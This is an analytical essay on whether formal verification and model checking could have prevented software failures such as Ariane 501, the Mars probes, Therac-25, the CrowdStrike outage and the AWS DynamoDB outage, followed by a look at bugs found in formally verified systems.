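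We can now add one rule to the model, which stops every running unit if the flight produces a value the software can't handle. The search then goes from both units running to both stopped in one step, or in two if the model lets them stop one after the other, as they did on flight 501. The search needs no information about BH, 16-bit integers or the trajectory.

Whether the modellers would have written the second rule depends on what they thought could go wrong. Limiting the model to one random fault is reasonable if faults are independent. If each unit has a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, the chance that both fail is one in a million. This calculation doesn't hold for a shared software fault, because a condition that stops one unit also stops the other. If such a fault has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing on a flight, the chance of losing both units is also about one in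 1,000. On Ariane 5, this software was close to certain to stop both units.

The Board found a culture within the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures", which suggests that the project would have built the first model. The project also had some reason to think it had tested the redundancy, because its closed-loop simulations covered equipment failures and how the rocket recovered from them. But the modules that simulated the SRIs could fail only in ways their developers had anticipated.

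Later work on the same rocket made a similar choice, though for a different purpose. *Modeling and Validation of a Software Architecture for the Ariane-5 Launcher* (Ober, Graf and Lesens, 2006) used a model checker to examine the program in the on-board computer, mainly to see whether its tasks would finish on time. A team from the launcher's manufacturer built the model by hand from the existing code. One property was that if a valve fails while the main engine ignites, the launcher must not lift off, and all valves must close within two seconds. A longer draft by the same researchers, *A case study in UML model-based dynamic validation*, describes how the model represents a hardware failure as a free choice. Each time the program tries to open a valve, the valve may open or fail to, and the search follows both branches.

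The model included valve failures but not computer failures. The researchers left out the replicated processors that run the program on the real rocket, as well as the numerical correctness of the control algorithms. Given their aim, this was a sensible way to keep the search manageable. As a result, however, an expert team working on Ariane 5's own software ten years after the accident could complete a serious model-checking study that would not have shown the loss of two identical units or the overflow of a number.

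If the project had built the second model and believed the result, it might have made a better repair than protecting BH. The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, that engineers consider confining an exception to the task in which it occurs, and that the project reconsider which components are critical, taking software failures into account. If the SRI had confined the exception to the alignment task, the rest of its software could have kept calculating attitude, and flight 501 would probably have survived even though nobody knew about the problem with BH.

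The second model assumes what is in dispute, that the software contains a fault the flight triggers, and shows that both units then stop. A project that considered its software correct until somebody showed otherwise could have accepted the logic and denied that the condition would ever arise. To answer this, the modellers would have had to include the conversion and say how large x can get, which depends on which of the three flights they assume. With Ariane 4's trajectory, the refined model reports no problem, and with Ariane 5's it finds the accident.

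### The link that decides

The first of the five links in a prevention claim is that somebody analyses the SRI's code. This was doubtful in practice, but a simple rule could have ensured it, such as the review of all embedded software that the Board later asked for. The second link holds easily for an analyser, because any overflow check covers the conversion of BH.

The third and fourth links conflict. Leaving the inputs open makes the third link safe, since the description then includes every flight, but it also produces the most alarms and gives engineers the least reason to believe any one of them. Narrowing the inputs makes the remaining alarms more credible, but the analysis is then reliable only if the assumed trajectory is right. An analyst at the supplier who wanted to reduce the alarms would most likely have used the trajectory of Ariane 4, the rocket the unit was designed for,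 and the fault does not appear on that trajectory.

Xavier Rival, one of Astrée's developers, seems to locate the problem in much the same place. His *Automatic verification of safety critical softwares* (2012) lists "failure to assess the range of inputs" first among Ariane 501's design issues. His lecture *Static Analysis of Embedded Systems* traces the accident to wrong assumptions that came with the old software, and leaves aside what to do when a specification is wrong.

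Whether the analysis would have prevented the accident depends on the fourth link, belief. Without new information, the SRI's supplier could have flagged the conversion only by running the analysis with no input range. The engineers already knew about the problem this would have flagged, and they had already explained it away. The claim that analysis would have detected the problem is therefore sound, but there is little reason to think this project would have acted on the warning.

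A change in the rules could have strengthened it considerably. If the project had required engineers to cite a number from the current rocket's trajectory before closing any warning, the old reason would not have been enough, and they would have had to ask for the trajectory data that the specification left out. The fifth link would then have been easy, since the code for BV already showed how to protect a conversion and alignment had no use after lift-off. Once the engineers had the trajectory, they would hardly have needed the analyser. A reviewer who knew Ariane 4's peak BH and the ratio between the two rockets' velocities could have found the problem with one multiplication.

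## The same claim on four other failures

On Ariane, one multiplication could have exposed the fault, but one of the two numbers was missing from the SRI's specification. Other systems have also failed where parts met, even though each part did what its builders intended. *Software is infrastructure*, the 2025 case for verification, argues that prevention, through more careful validation and formal verification, is the only way to avoid the costs of such failures. Four failures often come up in this argument, alongside the Patriot missile failure of 1991, a stock example in the literature on abstract interpretation. These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how often verification prevents accidents, but they can show what each claim of prevention depends on.

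### Pounds and newtons

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, during the engine burn that should have put it into orbit around Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to software on the ground. On the way to Mars, the spacecraft fired small thrusters to take excess spin out of its reaction wheels, and each firing slightly changed its path. The ground program SM_FORCES calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

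The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of the thruster firings by that factor. They had aimed for a first closest approach of 226 km above the planet. Later calculations put the actual approach at 57 km, and the spacecraft could not have survived below 80 km.

The method that seems made for this fault is unit checking, which treats a unit as part of a number's type. A unit checker stores each unit as powers of basic units, so a newton-second is kg·m·s⁻¹. It adds the powers when a program multiplies two numbers, subtracts them when it divides, and rejects any addition or assignment that mixes different units. A navigation program that divides impulse by mass to get a change in velocity would pass:

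(kg·m·s⁻¹) ÷ kg = m·s⁻¹.

The checker also has to record scale, because pound-force seconds and newton-seconds both measure impulse, and a tool that compared only the kinds of quantity would accept either. Suppose a firing gives 10 pound-force seconds, or about 44.5 newton-seconds, to the spacecraft, which had a mass of 629 kg at launch. Its velocity changes by 44.5 / 629, or about 0.071 metres per second. A program that reads the 10 as newton-seconds calculates about 0.016 metres per second.

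JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* quotes the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, on the failure to recognise and correct "this simple error". The conversion is simple, but a checker running on either program alone could have found nothing wrong, because SM_FORCES could be consistent in pounds and the navigation software consistent in newtons, with only unlabelled numbers in the file between them. F#, a programming language with built-in unit checking, has the same limit. Its compiler discards the units after checking them, so a program that reads numbers from a file has to attach units again, and the programmer decides which.

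Unit checking therefore has to cover both the program that writes the file and the one that reads it. The file could carry a unit beside each number, so that the reading program could convert or reject the number. Or both teams could write and read the file through a shared routine that accepts only newton-seconds, in which case SM_FORCES would not have compiled until somebody converted its output. Either way, somebody has to label the thruster data correctly at the start. If a programmer had entered the manufacturer's figures and assumed they were metric, the check would have passed despite the error.

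On Mars Climate Orbiter, SM_FORCES broke a correct written rule, whereas the SRI met its specification and still failed. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) blames a verification process that did not confirm that the navigation software met its requirements. That supports verification in general more than any formal method, since an engineer could have checked one output file against the interface specification. The spacecraft also calculated its own velocity changes in the right units and sent them to Earth, and the board thought that an early comparison with tracking data might have exposed the problem.

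The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that someone would have applied unit checking to this program. According to the board, the team lacked training in recognising which ground software was critical to the mission, and it was unclear whether anyone had independently verified it. A rule requiring unit checking for every program on the project would have removed that doubt.

Getting engineers to believe the finding would have been less of a problem than on Ariane, because a program that failed the unit check wouldn't have compiled until someone fixed it. On the actual mission, file errors kept the navigators from using the data for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of starting to use it in April 1999, they could see that it underestimated the effect of the firings. They tried to resolve the discrepancy by e-mail instead of the formal procedure for reporting anomalies,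 and it was still open when the spacecraft reached Mars five months later. The prevention claim therefore holds for a shared interface that enforces units, but not for a checker that each team runs on its own code.

### A signal from the landing legs

The orbiter's investigators reported in seven weeks because a second spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, was due to land on 3 December 1999. They recommended that its team verify the consistent use of units throughout. Nobody heard from the lander after it arrived, and the suspected cause was unrelated to units.

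JPL's official report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, gives premature shutdown of the descent engines as the most probable cause of the lander's loss. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded high above the ground, the movement probably set off a brief false signal, and the software stored it. When the software began using the sensors later in the descent, it treated the stored signal as a landing and stopped the engines.

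The diagnosis is an inference, since the lander sent no data on its way down. Investigators identified several potential faults that could have ended the mission, according to a column in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. This uncertainty limits any claim of prevention, however good the method. If the diagnosis had an 80% chance of being right, a method certain to find this fault would have had at most an 80% chance of preventing the actual failure.

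Blackburn, Busser and colleagues (2001) make the claim for a formal method in *Mars Polar Lander fault identification using model-based testing*. They applied a toolset called the Test Automation Framework to the lander's software. In model-based testing, engineers write a precise model of what the software should do, and a tool derives test cases from it. This is more systematic than choosing tests by hand, but it doesn't prove that the program is correct.

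A toy version of the landing logic shows what such a model has to contain:

```
at each reading:           if a leg sensor is on, landed := true
once listening has begun:  if landed, stop the engines
```

The property to check is that the engines stop only when the lander is on the ground. Whether the check finds the fault depends on when a sensor can come on in the model.

If the model lets the sensors come on only at touchdown, the property holds, and a model checker proves the faulty program safe. If it lets them come on at any time, a search finds the accident in three steps: the legs unfold and `landed` becomes true, the signal ends, and listening begins. But a repaired program also fails under this model, because a false signal during the last seconds of descent would stop the engines whatever the software did earlier, so engineers would have good reason to reject the model as too pessimistic.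 If the model allows false signals only while the legs unfold, the search finds the fault, and a program that resets `landed` when listening begins passes. To write this version, somebody has to know or suspect how the legs behave.

The modeller could get round this by requiring that readings taken before listening begins have no effect on the engines. That rule concerns only the program, and the toy code breaks it. The modeller can write the rule without knowing anything about the legs, but has to think that early readings are worth a rule.

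The modellers knew the suspected cause beforehand, since their abstract gives it before describing the method. The abstract also calls the effect of the legs' extension "unanticipated", so a model limited to what the project had anticipated would have had the same gap. The modellers also knew from hindsight which part of the lander's software to model. The *Dr. Dobb's* column has a similar bias, since it invites readers to review a program they know is faulty.

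Blackburn also had an interest in the result, as co-inventor of the T-VEC testing system. *Interface-Driven Model-Based Test Automation* (Blackburn, Busser and Nauman, 2002) presented the general approach at a testing conference. A fairer trial would give a team the requirements for all the lander's software, without the investigators' findings, and count both the real faults and the false leads. The reconstruction is good evidence that a model can express the fault, but weak evidence that a team would have built that model in time. If a team had built it, the last steps would have been easy, because a short test case is hard to dispute and resetting one variable would have fixed the fault.

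### A proof with a well-behaved nurse

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The X-ray beam was safe only if a turntable had moved a part called the flattener into its path.

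The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam until the turntable was in position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that had evolved from its earlier machines. De Florio observes that people assumed the Therac-20's software had no faults because the machine had caused no accidents. In the notation W, S ⊢ R, the statement "the hardware blocks an unsafe beam" was part of W for the Therac-20 but false for the Therac-25. AECL had made this change itself, so unlike the SRI's supplier, it didn't need another company's data to know about it.

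One fault depended on how fast the operator typed. Setting the bending magnets took about 8 seconds. If the operator edited the treatment data during that time, the software could miss the change, according to Computing Cases, a teaching website. The machine could then fire with settings that did not match the screen.

The accidents have attracted modellers ever since, including Muffy Thomas, who in 1994 described the machine in LOTOS, a formal language for processes that run side by side. The most useful study for testing the prevention claim is Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, because they checked the same machine against more than one description of its operator. They modelled the terminal, the beam and the turntable as three small state machines, with the safety property

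G(XFIRED → FLATMODE).

G means "at every moment", so the formula requires the flattener to be in place whenever the machine has just fired an X-ray beam. In the model, the nurse chooses X-ray or electron mode, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b". If the nurse behaves this way, standard model checking shows that the Therac-25 is safe.

The researchers then calculated which extra actions by the nurse the Therac-25 could tolerate. Pressing "enter" repeatedly does no harm. But if the nurse chooses electron mode, moves the cursor up, changes to X-ray and fires quickly, the beam can reach the patient before the flattener is in place. The Therac-20 tolerates this sequence. The calculation took about five seconds. When the researchers changed the terminal to ignore all key presses between "beam ready" and the turntable's arrival, the Therac-25 became as tolerant as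 the Therac-20.

So the same tool can prove the same machine safe or find a deadly fault in it, depending on how the nurse is modelled. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) points out that editing was an allowed function, and that the operator could not tell from the interface whether the machine had registered an edit. AECL's engineers would have included editing from the start if they had worked from the list of functions. The claim is therefore stronger here than for Ariane, because the information was in AECL's own design. But the engineers would have missed editing if they had worked from the intended treatment procedure, as the 2023 study does in its first step.

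Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, tried to take this choice away from the modeller. They asked language models to list realistic deviations, then used exhaustive checking on the results. For the Therac-25, the researchers judged six of GPT-5.2's nine deviations feasible, and eight of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 21. The check on GPT-5.2's list showed that the machine is unsafe if the operator can choose a mode again after selecting electrons. The approach is promising, but the Therac-25 accidents are among the most discussed in software engineering and were probably in both models' training data, so it still needs testing on a machine whose faults have not been published.

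These models also simplify the real program. In the 2023 scenario, the nurse changes from electrons to X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* describes the opposite change in the accident at Tyler, Texas, where the operator had typed "x" (X-rays) by mistake and corrected it to "e" (electrons). The models are based on published accounts and reproduce the kind of race that harmed patients, not the code that AECL shipped.

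Some of the danger was visible in that code without considering how a nurse used the machine. *Therac-25 software development and design* describes tasks that shared memory with no real synchronisation, so one task could change a value while another was using it. A tool that looks for conflicts over shared data, like the one researchers ran on Ariane's code after the accident, could have listed these places. The list might have been too long to be useful, because the whole program communicated in this way. Leveson and Turner trace the last overdose to a one-byte counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass and made the software skip a check on the turntable. An overflow checker could target this, but the program was in assembly language, where a byte may legally wrap round, so an analyst would have had to decide to treat that as an error.

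The prevention claim is weakest at the beginning and the end of the chain. The company considered its software proven by use, so it had little reason to analyse it, and model checking dates only from the early 1980s. The claim is stronger in the middle, since a model checker would have produced a list of keystrokes that anyone could try on the machine. At Tyler, the hospital's physicist and the operator did reproduce the malfunction by typing quickly, but only after the harm was done. Computing Cases describes how one repair fixed only part of the editing problem and left another potential race in place. Model checking works well for rechecking a repaired version, provided the model includes the variables involved.

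### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers around the world crashed after CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out an update to its Falcon software. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an illegal memory access can crash the whole computer. The update was a data file of patterns for Falcon to look for and contained no new code.

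CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a mismatch dating from February. A definitions file specified 21 input fields for a certain type of pattern, but the code supplied only 20 values. Until July, every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the patterns added in July required a specific value there, so the program read past the end of its array and the computer crashed. Microsoft's *Windows security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) also examines the crash as an out-of-bounds read.

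CrowdStrike had a program, the Content Validator, that checked each file before release. Let i be the number of the field that a pattern refers to. The read is safe if

1 ≤ i ≤ 20,

but the validator worked from the definitions file and ensured only that

1 ≤ i ≤ 21.

An out-of-bounds read is a standard target for verification. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software model checker, and *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025), a study of memory-safety proofs, both cite the outage. In the public argument that followed, some people wanted developers to use language models to rewrite all kernel software with formal proofs. Others replied that proofs raise the cost of software at least tenfold. Systems such as OSS-Verify, which now proves library code free of memory errors, have weakened that objection since 2024.

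*Analyzing CrowdStrike's root cause analysis*, a blog post, argues that the company's repairs amount to plugging holes, and that safety has to be part of the design, tools and languages from the start. It quotes guidance on the highest level of proof in SPARK, the provable subset of Ada. That level covers everything a program should do and suits only the most critical applications. This fault needed much less proof, because SPARK's Silver level, which proves the absence of run-time errors, covers array bounds.

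If analysts had treated the data file as arbitrary, they could not have proved the read safe, and the failed proof would have shown them the line at fault. The danger, as with the ATV's "known facts", lies in what they might have assumed to complete the proof. If they had assumed that the validator guarantees i ≤ 21, the proof would still have failed, because the array holds 20 values, and the mismatch would have been obvious. If they had assumed instead that a validated file never refers to a missing value, the proof would have succeeded on a false assumption. An engineer might regard the two assumptions as the same promise, but only the first would have exposed the fault.

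Checking a program while it runs raises the same question as the SRI's exception rule, namely what happens after a check fails. A program written in a language such as Rust would normally stop at the illegal read, but a driver that stops inside the kernel can still crash the computer. *CrowdStrike and Rust* (2024) asks whether running Falcon outside the kernel would have been enough, and imagines a security program that must approve every other program before the kernel runs it. If that security program fails, the kernel can either run nothing or run unapproved programs. CrowdStrike's bounds check, added on 25 July, prevents both the illegal read and the crash.

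Simpler measures would have worked too. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and one test with a specific value there would have crashed a test machine. Releasing the file to a few computers first would have limited the damage.

Even so, this is the strongest of the four prevention claims. By 2024 the tools were mature, no one had to invent the property, and engineers had five months to act. They could have judged the warning by comparing two numbers in their own company's files. They might have dismissed it because the validator checked every file and earlier ones had caused no trouble, but a sceptical colleague could have refuted that argument in an afternoon. One of CrowdStrike's fixes, developed on the day of the outage and put into use eight days later, made its build tools compare the two numbers automatically.

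### What the code alone could show

| Failure | Warning available from the code alone | Fact needed about the other side | Where the fact was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | Unprotected conversion of BH | How large BH gets on the new rocket | Trajectory data, combined with the supplier's calculation |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | None | The navigators expect newton-seconds | The interface specification |
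| Mars Polar Lander | None | Unfolding the legs can set off the sensors | The behaviour of the hardware |
| Therac-25 | Shared variables without synchronisation; a counter that wraps round | Operators edit quickly, and no interlock blocks the beam | The machine's own design and the people using it |
| CrowdStrike | Array read at a position taken from a file | The code supplies 20 values | The company's source code |

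Code alone could reveal only the faults that end in an operation a general tool already flags as suspect. The orbiter's numbers and the lander's stored signal were legal values, so no tool could have flagged them until somebody had written down what they meant.

When the code produces a warning, an engineer still needs a fact about the other side of the interface to decide whether the warning matters. In all three cases where the code could have produced a warning, a reassuring but wrong answer was available: BH had a large margin, the software had worked on the Therac-20, or the validator had checked the file. The strength of a prevention claim depends less on the power of the tool than on how easily someone could have checked that answer.

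Comparing the two sides was easiest for CrowdStrike, where a program could check one number against the other. The orbiter's interface document would have worked equally well if the project had turned it into code that both teams had to use. For Ariane, different companies held the two facts. The Therac-25's software depended on a person at a keyboard, and the lander's depended on a set of mechanical legs. A modeller can write down assumptions about either, but somebody has to watch the operator work, or unfold the legs with the sensors connected, to learn whether those assumptions are true.

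## What happened where software was verified before use

Projects that formally checked software before use are a fairer test of verification than claims made in hindsight, because their engineers had to choose what to check without knowing what would go wrong. Some of that software failed anyway, and researchers looked for faults in some of the rest.

### A deadlock in space

NASA's Remote Agent was an artificial intelligence program that planned a spacecraft's activities and carried them out without step-by-step commands from Earth. In April and May 1997, two years before it flew, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of it with SPIN, a model checker. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes that work and what followed.

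The group modelled the core of the Executive, the part of Remote Agent that runs many tasks at once. A task that needs something to stay true, such as a camera being on, locks that condition so that no other task can change it. A background process called the daemon compares the locks with the spacecraft's actual state whenever either changes. The group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model and checked two properties:

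- a task releases all its locks before it ends;
- if a locked condition breaks, every task that relies on it eventually stops.

Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, but each search took 20 seconds at most. The searches found five errors. Four were concurrency errors, which appear only when processes running at the same time execute their steps in a particular order. Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

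One of the errors was in the daemon, which worked roughly like this:

```
repeat forever
    compare the locks with the spacecraft's state
    if no event has arrived since the last comparison
        then sleep until the next event
```

If an event arrives after the daemon tests for new events but before it goes to sleep, the daemon sleeps anyway and misses the event. The group suggested putting the test and the sleep in a critical section, so that they run as a single step that nothing can interrupt.

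Tests rarely hit such a gap. If two processes take m and n steps, the number of orders in which their steps can interleave is

(m + n)! / (m! × n!),

which is 184,756 for two processes of ten steps each. A test run follows one of these orders, and the tester doesn't control which. A model checker covers all of them.

Remote Agent took control of the probe Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. By the next morning its Executive had stopped responding. Two processes in a different part of the Executive were each waiting for the other, because one had checked for new events and then gone to sleep without enclosing both steps in a critical section. More than 300 hours of system-level tests had not triggered this deadlock. The spacecraft was healthy, and the team completed the experiment that Friday.

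On the same day, the team gave the Ames group the source code and challenged it to find the error. The group knew only that the fault involved communication between the Executive and the planning program. Half the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday afternoon they passed these lines to the other half, explaining how the code worked but not where they suspected the bug was. By Sunday morning the second half had built a small model, and the model checker reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

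This is better evidence than the reconstruction of Mars Polar Lander, whose modellers knew the suspected cause in advance. But the Ames group still knew that an error existed and roughly what kind it was. People in both halves of the group also recognised the pattern from 1997, which Havelund and colleagues say greatly helped narrow the search. People found the error by reading the code, and the model checker then confirmed it. The weekend therefore shows how quickly a model checker can confirm a suspected error, but it is weaker evidence of whether a routine check of the whole Executive would have found the fault.

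The 1997 work missed the error for two reasons. Its purpose was to evaluate the technology, so the group had neither the task nor the resources to check everything, and the programmers wrote the faulty code after the work had ended. The method could find this kind of error and the people involved believed the results, but the flight still failed because nobody applied the method to the faulty code. A written rule that every test followed by a sleep needs a critical section might have protected the later code without another model.

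### The October 2025 outage at AWS

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a similar gap 26 years later. For the database DynamoDB, its engineers had long used TLA+, a language for describing designs so that a tool can model-check them. A discussion on the TLA+ mailing list, *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* (2025), quotes a 2022 paper in which Amazon reported that it had specified the core replication protocol in TLA+ and caught subtle bugs before release. The outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 started outside that protocol, in the software that manages DynamoDB's records in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

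AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the failure. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for directing traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect, so that the system survives if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last one applied. The failure took four steps:

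1. One Enactor checked its plan and then fell far behind.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up, which deletes plans far older than the one just applied.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one.

DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia then pointed to nothing, so customers and other AWS services couldn't connect. As on Deep Space 1, a process had acted on a check that was no longer valid.

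Younas (2025), an outsider, quickly reproduced this in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, using a SPIN model with one Planner and two Enactors. The final property he checked was that no process ever deletes the active plan. In his counterexample, the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2. The slower one then applies plan 3, making it the active plan, and the faster one deletes it in its next clean-up. Younas says that he had the benefit of hindsight and had to guess details of the real system.

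Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, started from ChatGPT's translation of Younas's model. The translation treated everything an Enactor does as one uninterrupted action, so no race could appear. When Demirbas split the action into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the checker found the deletion. The result depended on one modelling choice, as it did in modelling the Therac-25 nurse.

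Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer at AWS, said in a talk that the team had formal models for many other parts of DynamoDB but had not modelled this component beforehand (automatic transcript published by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). One participant in the mailing-list discussion thought nobody expected trouble because checking DNS records and then updating them in separate steps had worked for so long.

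Modelling the component when AWS designed it might not have prevented the outage. Afterwards, the team built a TLA+ model from old design documents and code comments and found that the original design was correct, but small changes had since made the code diverge from it. Howard said that a model from the start "wouldn't necessarily have helped us". The blog Surfing Complexity (2025) goes further, concluding that modelling at design time would not have caught the race because the race did not exist yet.

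That is true of a model that engineers build once and then stop using. A model that they compare with the code after every change might have caught the fault, and AWS did something like this afterwards. The team gave its AI assistant, Amazon Q, the model and the code that had been running on the day, and asked where they differed. Some differences were simplifications in the model, so people had to judge each one, but others had led to the race. The team then corrected the code and repeated the comparison. Before tools like this, checking the code against the model after every small change was too much work for most teams.

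Howard's account also contains an environment assumption. The engineers had considered that a slow Enactor might install a slightly old plan, and they regarded this as harmless. Suppose, as a simplification, that the clean-up deletes every plan at least k versions older than the newest one, n. A late plan v then survives only if

n − v < k.

The gap between the Enactors normally stays small because they compete for a lock and win it about equally often. On 19 October one Enactor lost several times in a row and waited after each loss, while the Planner kept producing new plans. The engineers had never imagined that a plan could get so old. They relied on a margin that had always been large enough, as Ariane's engineers had with BH.

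According to Howard, the deletion alone would have caused a short outage, because the Enactors constantly install new plans. But each update also changes a second record, which lets operators return to the previous plan. The code couldn't handle the case where that plan no longer existed, so every Enactor got stuck, and operators took more than two and a half hours to restore the records by hand. Computer Enhance criticizes AWS for describing this second fault in barely a sentence. Neither Younas nor Demirbas modeled the second record, so a team that had built their models would have learned how the plan could be deleted but not why the system would fail to recover.

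### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Deep Space 1 and DynamoDB's DNS software failed in code that nobody had modelled. In the next cases, the developers had proved the running code correct, not just a model of it.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers, even when messages arrive late or machines fail. The researchers read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs.

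Eleven bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. They affected the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system. Verdi's server relied on one operating system call returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when it received only part of one. Chapar's servers accepted duplicate network packets, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. In another case the failing function was itself verified, but Verdi's proof covered what the function calculates and not how much memory it uses. A server ran out of space when it had to bring another one up to date after 500,000 missed requests.

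Two bugs were in specifications. In one case, IronFleet's server carries out a repeated request only once, but the specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew this, and that their definition of correctness didn't include the feature.

Three of the bugs were in verification tools. IronFleet's build tool reported success if the prover crashed, even for a program that asserted something false. The package that users downloaded contained mismatched libraries that made the prover crash.

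Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer made servers crash or hang, which is serious in systems meant to keep working when machines fail. When told of the bugs, Chapar's developers replied that their consistency guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model assumes. In Jackson and Zave's notation, they defended "if W and S, then R" but conceded that W, the assumptions about the environment, was false.

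The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with one another, and found none, although such protocols are notoriously hard to program. In a year of bug reports on four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system.

### Random programs against a proved compiler

The cleanest comparison comes from a test of compilers that used the same method on verified and unverified software. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with only one correct result. They ran each program through several compilers and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the others was almost certainly wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested,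 including commercial ones, produced wrong code for some valid program.

CompCert, a compiler that Airbus later used, had a machine-checked proof, but the proof did not cover its front end, the part that reads the source program. Six bugs were found there, and the main developer responded by extending the proof to some of that code.

A second problem was in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction stores a memory offset in a 16-bit field, but the description omitted that limit, so the compiler produced an instruction with the offset −44,432, which doesn't fit. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the missing limit was the same kind that was exceeded on flight 501. It did no harm here because the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the value, as the developers had expected.

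Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stage of every compiler they tested except CompCert, which is formally verified. This stage rearranges programs to run faster. They also spent about six years of processor time looking for cases where a 2011 development version of CompCert produced wrong code, and found none.

### Bug hunts in 2026

With AI agents, searches like this take much less work. In April 2026, a post on kirancodes.me described a test of lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The program's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. Over a weekend, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

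The agent did find two bugs. One let it write past the end of a memory block in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on, and the other let it make lean-zip stop working. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the test's conclusion that both bugs lay outside what the proofs cover. The developers had trusted the runtime and written no specification that ruled out the lean-zip bug. The main theorem couldn't have ruled it out, since it covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can send any file.

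People have argued more angrily about cryptographic software. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libraries that the verification company Cryspen had promoted as verified. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. In another, an integer overflow could make the program reuse a number that it must use only once.

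Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes Cryspen's response that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". By the count of Kobeissi, whose company is Symbolic Software, four vulnerabilities were outside the unverified code. The company's later *The Verification Facade* (2026) raised the total to 16 and listed wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms among the causes. An axiom is a statement the prover accepts without proof, and a false one may let it prove anything. Cryspen can say its proofs exclude the errors they were meant to exclude, but a customer who reads "verified" reasonably expects the specification to be right too.

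Neither side is neutral, since one sells verified software and the other's reputation rests partly on having found flaws in that software. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) reports that the developers of an older library, HACL\*, generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified sources, and that about 1,800 further lines came from elsewhere. The company acknowledges several bugs in nine years of use.

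Proof checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting an invalid few-line proof of a theorem whose real Lean proof is 13 million lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. The bug doesn't make honest proofs wrong, but it matters if a proof's author gains by getting it accepted. Fonseca and colleagues warned in 2017 that errors in verification tools become more important when the programmer is an adversary.

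### How much the proofs removed

A proof guarantees only the stated property, under its assumptions, so it isn't surprising that the remaining bugs lay outside the proofs. The studies also give evidence of how well the proofs held up and how many problems remained.

The proved parts held up very well. By the same arithmetic as for simulated flights, a fault that appears in more than about one run in 35 million had less than a 5% chance of going undetected in 105 million runs of lean-zip. The agent's inputs may not resemble an attacker's, so the figure is only a guide, but few unverified programs would survive such a search. Together with the results for CompCert and the three protocols, this is strong evidence that proofs can nearly eliminate the errors they address.

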